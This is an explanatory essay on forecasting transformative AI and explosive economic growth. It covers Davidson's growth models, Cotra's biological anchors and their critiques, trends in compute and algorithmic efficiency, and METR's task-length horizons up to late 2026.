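On this view, the original prediction of 7% growth is not necessarily absurd. Davidson thinks it may indicate how fast the economy could grow if population were as large as output could support. A forecaster can use it to judge what might follow if something restored the link between population and output, but not when that will happen.

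The fitted curve is also an uncertain guide to what would follow. Developers can copy an AI system, which nobody can do with a trained scientist, and an AI worker might need more or fewer resources than a person does. People may refuse to hand some tasks over to AI, and returns to research may diminish at a different rate when AI systems do it. Growth could therefore accelerate much faster or more slowly than it did when the extra researchers were people. Davidson expects the restored link to make growth faster, but the historical record can't establish how fast it would be.

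Even AI that did all research might not make growth accelerate. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines do the research but people still produce the goods. Output and the stock of research machines it pays for then grow only in proportion to technology. In the notation above, *k* is 1, so if *λ* is also 1, growth accelerates only if *β* is below 1. With Bloom's estimate of 3.1 for *β*, growth would eventually slow down.

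Davidson still expects AI that does all research to produce explosive growth. Research effort would rise sharply during the changeover, speeding up growth for a while. The reply he finds most convincing is that AI researchers could also work out how to automate the production of goods. If machines could make everything, including more machines, growth would accelerate no matter how hard ideas were to find. He adds that ideas may be easier to find in the fields that matter most for building AI. The estimates he cites imply a *β* of about 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software, both well below 1. But these estimates are based on technical performance, and better chips do not raise total output in the same proportion.

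### Davidson's case for explosive growth by 2100

Davidson's argument does not depend on Roodman's curve continuing. He argues that if AI could replace human workers well enough, even models that economists designed to explain the steady growth since 1900 would predict explosive growth. In those models, extra machines currently add less and less to output because there are too few people to use them. AI that could do human work would remove this limit.

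He puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying the two gives a probability above 10% for explosive growth by 2100. His own estimate, in an appendix, is about 30%.

The first of these probabilities comes from evidence about AI. Davidson cites a survey in which AI researchers gave full automation about a 30% or 60% chance by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. Cotra's method gave about 70% for human-level AI by the same year, while Davidson's own estimate from comparable research efforts in history gave about 15%. A reader who now thinks advanced AI is much more likely would raise the total probability of explosive growth, but even if advanced AI were certain to arrive, a one-third chance that it led to explosive growth would keep the total at about 33%.

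Most economists would probably give a much lower figure. In the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find, all the experts thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. They rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. They saw growth rates for the twentieth century but not for earlier periods, and the survey had no questions about AI or about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts expect ordinary growth, but weaker evidence that they considered and rejected the argument for explosive growth.

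Critics can also doubt that more people, or more AI systems, would produce faster growth. Davidson's best historical evidence is Kremer's comparison of five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Kremer ranked them by population around 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500, and the two rankings matched exactly. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But five cases are few, and other differences could explain part of the result. Eurasia, for example, seems to have had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia.

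Davidson argues that countries share ideas, so the theory applies to the world, or to regions as isolated as those in Kremer's comparison. Belgium, for example, doesn't grow mainly through Belgian inventions. The fact that small countries often grow faster than large ones today therefore need not contradict the theory.

If explosive growth were near, the economy should already show some sign of it. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for this, using American data on productivity, wages and investment up to about 2014. He found no movement towards explosive growth in five of them, and the other two suggested it would not arrive until roughly 2100. In response, Davidson lowered his probability that explosive growth would occur by 2040. He did not lower his probability for the second half of the century, because national statistics may lag far behind a new technology.

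By October 2026, AI was affecting world growth mainly through spending on equipment. According to Khaleej Times, the IMF credited AI investment with offsetting part of the damage from high energy prices. *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the IMF still called medium-term prospects "lackluster" and was unsure whether AI would make productivity grow faster. Building data centres raises output while construction continues, but explosive growth would require the AI systems inside them to do enough work to pay for many more data centres.

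Davidson also concedes that regulation, scarce materials, slow physical experiments or a few tasks that only people can do might hold growth below 30% a year. He puts the chance of this at less than half, but says he has spent very little time on the question. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed the report, suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy that deals with it grows more slowly. Whether that counted as explosive growth would depend on how much of the virtual economy's output statisticians included in GWP.

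## Forecasting from training compute

Davidson's argument leaves a forecaster looking for other evidence of when AI could do most human work, and training compute is an obvious candidate. Researchers can measure it in a standard unit, unlike ideas or data quality, and it has grown fairly regularly since about 2010. More compute also helps make AI better. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Work on "scaling laws" has found that models improve in a regular way as developers scale up training.

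Forecasters can also project the price of computation and a developer's budget separately, since together these determine how much compute the developer can use and there is independent evidence about both. Roodman's growth curve isn't divided into causes like these, so if growth falls below the curve, a forecaster can't use the model to find out why.

To forecast a date from a compute trend, a forecaster must estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to do this. Cotra warned that the report might contain errors and asked readers not to share its charts widely, but it became the standard reference for AI timelines in the early 2020s.

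### The biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She started with the amount needed with 2020 algorithms and dealt with later improvements separately. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked to biology for a comparable amount of computation. She counted it in several ways, which she called biological anchors.

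Two of the anchors are based on computation that took place in nature. The lifetime anchor is the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

The neural network anchors start from the brain's speed instead. They assume that a transformative model does about as much computation per "subjective second" as the brain does per second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. The training compute is then roughly

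computation per subjective second × number of training examples × effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about one subjective second. A model that learns to run research projects might get feedback only when a project ends.

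Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives round figures for the first two terms, 10^16 operations per subjective second and 10^13 training examples. Multiplying them gives 10^29 FLOP for a horizon of one second. The total rises to 10^32 for a thousand seconds (about 17 minutes), 10^35 for a million seconds (12 days) and 10^38 for a billion seconds (32 years). Cotra split this range into short, medium and long horizons and adjusted each estimate based on existing machine learning, so her medians aren't exactly in the middle of these intervals.

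The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but assumes the model has only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
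| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lifetime anchor also implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty.

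Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach. Combining the anchors is difficult. A weighted average treats them as rival hypotheses, so the resulting range is as wide as the disagreement between them. If they were independent, noisy measurements of the same number, combining them would give a much narrower range. Averaging seems more sensible here, because a lifetime of learning and a billion years of evolution aren't really measurements of the same quantity.

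### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then estimated how much computation developers could afford each year. She expected spending on training to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it fell by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

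If algorithms also take two and a half years to halve the requirement, then effective compute after 2025 grows each year by a factor of

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050, ignoring the limits, this multiplies effective compute by about 6 billion.

For each year, the model adds up the probability of every compute requirement that developers could meet by then. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI by early dates, because regulation or other obstacles might delay it. She also thought it underestimated the chance by late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

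Karnofsky called this the best available method for estimating AI timelines, but conceded that it was less direct than modelling the spread of a disease and had a much shorter history than climate modelling.

### Cotra's later forecasts

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

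Her main reason was that she now thought a model that automated most of the work of machine-learning research would be enough, because it could speed up the development of the remaining capabilities. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly in science. The narrower model might be smaller and might need only short-horizon training. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten.

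One finding about training efficiency seemed to imply either an earlier or a later date, depending on how a forecaster used it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that developers could use a given amount of compute most efficiently by training on more data, relative to the model's size, than earlier work had suggested. For a forecaster who fixes the level of performance, this implies an earlier date, because developers can reach that level with less compute. But Cotra's method fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, so a larger data requirement means a later date. Commenters on her update found it odd that a discovery that made training more efficient should delay the forecast, and this is a reason to doubt that forecasters should base model size on the brain.

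Cotra has since forecast other milestones. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of that year at 10%, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at more than three quarters of its previous rate. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". Cotra, who now works at METR, expects AI that outperforms the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*. These milestones are more specific than transformative AI, so her forecasts for them don't directly revise her 2040 median, but they suggest a much earlier date than 2050.

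### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the report's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). In his view, Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. He thought her large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later estimates put the gain at about 200%.

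Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a leading model of 2012. By 2019 this had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody has built one, so researchers can't optimise for it directly as they could for a narrow, well-defined test. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

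Alexander thinks the adjustment went the wrong way. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between tasks and tends to be slower on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task compared with improving the best models of the 2020s.

Davidson built a model on Cotra's work, adding the effect of AI on AI research and the economy. Alexander used figures from *Takeoff Speeds Update*, John Crox's 2025 review of that model. The table below compares the growth rates in Crox's review with Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

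| Input | Cotra's assumption, annual growth after 2025 | Crox's figures, mostly from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.4-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35 to 1.6-fold |
| Training compute | 1.9-fold | 4 to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

Training compute has grown by more than the product of the first two rows, partly because developers have also run their chips for longer on each model. The spending comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, because Crox's figures mostly cover the rapid rise.

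By Crox's account, the growth rates explain only part of the error, although Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves the arrival of advanced AI to 2030. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. He based this cut on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admits is hard to ground in data. The earlier date therefore depends partly on a new estimate of how much compute is enough, the least certain number in the original method.

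Cotra's range should also have been wider. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said this was because she used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. If she had given each a probability distribution, as she did for the compute requirement, the model would have put more weight on early dates.

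### Compute and algorithms since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the largest runs grew more than 1,600-fold in five years, or about 4.4-fold a year.

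Grok 4 was released in July 2025. If the trend had continued, a training run five times as large would have existed a year later. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the absence of a larger known run is only weak evidence of a slowdown. But this secrecy also makes compute harder to measure, which weakens one of the main arguments for using it. Regular growth has also misled forecasters before. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported a much faster trend, and Epoch AI later found evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published the analysis.

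Large training runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more than estimates of compute. The older studies that Cotra used estimated that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every 13 to 36 months, an efficiency gain of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but this partly reflects cheaper chips and other savings, so it doesn't measure training efficiency.

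If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If algorithms improve only 1.3-fold, it grows 6.5-fold.

### How an error in the requirement changes the date

The faster effective compute grows, the less it matters if a forecaster gets the requirement wrong. If effective compute is multiplied by *g* each year, an error of *n* orders of magnitude moves the date by

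*n* / log₁₀(*g*) years

An error of five orders of magnitude moves the date by a little over four years (5/1.18) with 15-fold annual growth, and by more than ten years (5/0.48) with threefold growth.

| Annual growth of effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Five orders of magnitude | All 13 between the lifetime and evolution medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 12.6 | 33 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 10.5 | 27 |
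| 6.5-fold | 1.2 | 6.2 | 16 |
| 15-fold | 0.85 | 4.3 | 11 |

If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP used as much effective compute as a run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about ten times the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor. The table starts from this figure in mid-2025 and shows when a single training run would reach the medians for her other anchors.

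| Anchor | 15-fold growth | 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | end of 2027 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | early 2030 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2032 | 2042 |
| Evolution | 2035 | 2050 |

At 15-fold growth, even the evolution anchor, once widely seen as an absurdly large requirement, gives a date in the 2030s. A forecaster who trusted that growth rate could be very unsure of the requirement and still expect transformative AI within about ten years. But the calculation assumes that 15-fold growth would continue for all of that time and that enough effective compute would produce a transformative model.

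### Whether anyone can know the requirement

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a dialogue he wrote in 2021. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

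Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need with that knowledge. Moravec could chart only the first of these. Not knowing even one of the other two was enough to make his predicted date worthless, however good his chart was.

Defenders of Cotra's method can reply that Moravec made an avoidable mistake by counting the computation needed to run a brain and leaving out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec had no way to know this, because in 1988 researchers couldn't train large neural networks and most AI programs needed little training. A forecaster in 2020 likewise had to assume that current methods would be the ones that mattered. He compares the brain's computation to its power consumption, which nobody would use to forecast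 AI, because the first such systems will use energy quite differently from the brain.

Biological anchors might still provide an upper limit on the arrival date of transformative AI. If training a brain-sized network by known methods would work, methods that need less compute could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky doubted the premise and suspected that the language models of the time would stop improving if developers only made them larger. Karnofsky also sees the method as a way to set bounds rather than to pinpoint a date. He emphasises that developers will probably pass some of its most extreme milestones this century.

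Evidence since then has supported Cotra on this point. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new approach has replaced deep learning. He also finds that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck.

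Alexander also argues that tests of the length of tasks that models can complete have ruled out the shortest horizons. This doesn't seem to follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training, whereas the tests measure what a finished model can do. If a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word can complete tasks that take people hours, short-horizon training may have produced more capable models than Cotra expected.

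Yudkowsky also objects to treating algorithmic progress as equivalent to extra compute. If it were, older methods could match newer ones given enough compute. By his reckoning, Cotra's assumptions imply that AI researchers using the techniques of 2006 could match any result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He finds this absurd, because deep networks hardly worked in 2006 and adding compute did little to improve them. Assuming faster algorithmic progress doesn't remove the problem, because some discoveries make possible what no affordable amount of compute could do before. Effective compute is probably a reasonable measure over a few years of gradual change in methods, but a poor one over several decades.

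The objection from ignorance therefore remains strong against any particular requirement. Forecasters have responded by trying to derive a requirement from the performance of actual AI models, as Lifland and colleagues did with time horizons in their original forecasting model.

### Progress with less training compute

Compute is an input, and developers can make a better model without using more of it. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judges that GPT-5 probably didn't start from a substantially better pretrained model, one that has learned from a large body of text but had no further training. Redwood sees this as some evidence that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. In early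 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 while apparently spending much less on development. Its improvements included a better form of mixture of experts, an approach that uses only some parts of a network for each word. In 2021, Yudkowsky had given mixture of experts as an example of something that might upset Cotra's calculation, though he didn't expect it to succeed.

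A compute forecaster can count these gains as algorithmic progress, and the 3-fold annual figure already includes many of them. But the more progress comes from algorithms, the more the forecast depends on a quantity that researchers measure badly. The forecast also leaves out the compute that models use while answering questions, which Alexander credits with a jump, starting in about 2024, in the length of tasks they could complete.

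The final training run may also be a small part of what a company spends on computing. In a discussion of Crox's review, one participant cited Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. That makes the run about 6% of the total. The rest pays for serving customers and for experiments, including those that lead to better algorithms. A company could therefore use much more compute to improve its models without enlarging its training runs. It could also enlarge the runs quickly for a few years by taking chips from other uses.

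### Money, power and data

The compute used in training runs can't grow fivefold a year for long. Crox thinks the trend can last until about 2030. He estimates that continuing it after that would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve its customers. He doubts that investors would pay for this unless advanced AI seemed very close. In 2025, Redwood also expected growth in compute to begin slowing around 2029.

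Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one Anthropic–Amazon data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. The data centre draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the cost of the largest data centres grew 2.5-fold a year from that level, it would pass $500 billion in three years and $1.3 trillion in four. Cotra's ceiling on spending for a single training run is 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would be roughly $300 billion for the United States. A data centre can be used for several training runs, so its cost can exceed the budget for any one of them, but not by enough to sustain this growth for a decade.

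Physical limits seem less likely to slow the growth of training compute before 2030. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, of the compute, power and data that developers would need to continue the present trend until then. The study found each potential bottleneck "likely to be surmountable". Data might become scarce if models have to be as large as the biological anchors imply. Cotra's median transformative model needed 22 trillion training examples, but a reader of her 2022 update cited an estimate that only about 3 trillion words and word fragments of text are publicly available. Video, audio and practice on tasks could make up some of the difference.

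A slowdown would matter most if the requirement turned out to be large. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the start of 2030 and threefold a year after that. Starting from Grok 4, training runs would still reach the medium-horizon median in early 2030, but they would reach the long-horizon median in 2035 instead of 2032, and the evolution median in 2043 instead of 2035. Slower growth in compute could also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments. Crox assumed that algorithmic progress would slow half as much as compute, but on the different grounds that the supply of skilled AI researchers might grow more slowly.

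Compute forecasts therefore give transformative AI the highest chance of arriving in any one year while spending is rising fast. In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the probability of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Some readers found the drop too steep, and one argued that uncertainty about when spending would slow should make it more gradual. Cotra replied that her numbers might shift with more thought, but she wasn't sure the pattern was a bad sign. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by 2040, developers would find it much harder to keep multiplying their budgets.

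## Forecasting from benchmark scores and task length

Test results measure what models can already do, so forecasters don't have to guess how much compute transformative AI would require. They also reflect improvements from every source, such as better reinforcement learning or more time to work on each answer, even when a company keeps its methods secret. Forecasters can revise their dates whenever a developer releases a new model.

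Forecasters still have to decide what level of ability matters, and an ordinary benchmark score is little help. A model that answers 80% of a set of exam questions is better than one that answers 60%, but the scores don't show how much more work it could do. METR's time horizon uses a more meaningful unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives another reason to use it. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, seem to fail more often because they can't string enough steps together than because they lack the skill or knowledge for a single step. METR also found that the time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether models would succeed at it.

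### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

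An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

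Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1, and the curve gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 29% |
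| 167 hours (a working month) | 9% |

The top and bottom rows come only from the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the table shows that the same model can have a horizon of minutes or of days, depending on how reliable it has to be.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the AI spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths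 problems counts as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR repeated the calculation with more tasks.

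| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier results.

METR's most recent update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is dated 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days. By the same account, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures are second-hand, but the doubling time is within the range of METR's January estimates for recent models.

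The horizon estimated for any one model is much less certain than the trend. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Retesting with the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In March it corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

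Equal proportional gains in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside this range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

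This could explain some of the recent speed-up. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. It doubled about every 2.6 months over that period, mostly across the easy stretch. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose from about one hour to a little over five, doubling about every four months. Growth seems to have slowed after the easy stretch, but it was still much faster than one doubling every seven months. Comparing pairs of models is a rough method, and the intervals around each estimate are wide.

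METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, so METR could not estimate from the data where it would level off.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI uses the scores of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is. It can therefore place models on a common scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, and the scale remains usable after any one benchmark becomes too easy.

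ECI points have no natural meaning, so forecasters often convert them into task lengths. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which by this rule is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This agrees well with METR's recent figures but doesn't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

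The conversion is mainly useful for models that METR has not measured. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes that the conversion still holds for tasks longer than those used to derive it.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, the time until it reaches a target is

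log₂(target / present horizon) × doubling time

A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). At 80% success, the starting point is 4 hours, so reaching 167 takes 5.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Months until 50% success on month-long tasks | Months until 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 | 19 |
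| 4 months | 14 | 22 |
| 7 months | 24 | 38 |

Counting from early 2026, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks between spring 2027 and spring 2028, and an 80% success rate between autumn 2027 and mid-2029.

The report of models finishing a working week's tasks allows a rough check of the doubling rate. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon when OpenAI released it in September 2026, the horizon had doubled about 1.3 times in six months, or once every four and a half months. That is close to the faster pace, but "about a working week" is vague and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

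These dates are not very sensitive to the starting point. If the true horizon in early 2026 was 8 hours instead of 16, each date would be one doubling time later, or four to seven months. The target matters more, because forecasters disagree by much more than a factor of two about how long a task a transformative system would have to complete.

### From a horizon to automated research

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To forecast a date for automated coding from it, the group has to decide how long a horizon would indicate an automated coder, allow for the difference between test tasks and real projects, and estimate how much AI will speed up its own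 development.

The allowance for the difference between test tasks and real projects can be large. Suppose an automated coder must handle real projects that last a month, or 167 working hours, and that a real project is as hard for AI as a test task ten times as long. The threshold on METR's scale then rises from 167 hours to 1,670. Reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 more months if each doubling takes four months.

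Perhaps no finite horizon is enough, a possibility Lifland and his colleagues now accept. A person with enough time can continue a project of almost any length, so an AI that could do the same might have no measurable limit. Its horizon would then have to grow hyperbolically, as world output does in Roodman's model. For example, if the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

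| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| A working lifetime (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 months | 29 months |
| No limit | infinite | never | 40 months |

Whether the trend is exponential or hyperbolic hardly changes the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks, but it largely determines the date for much longer ones. An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 better, so a forecaster who expects hyperbolic growth needs a reason to think progress will speed up.

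The main reason given is that AI has started to accelerate AI research. The most influential evidence for this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, according to Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

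This report changed the AI Futures Project's dates more than any other evidence. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

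The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even METR's Cotra calls for far more and better concrete evidence. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

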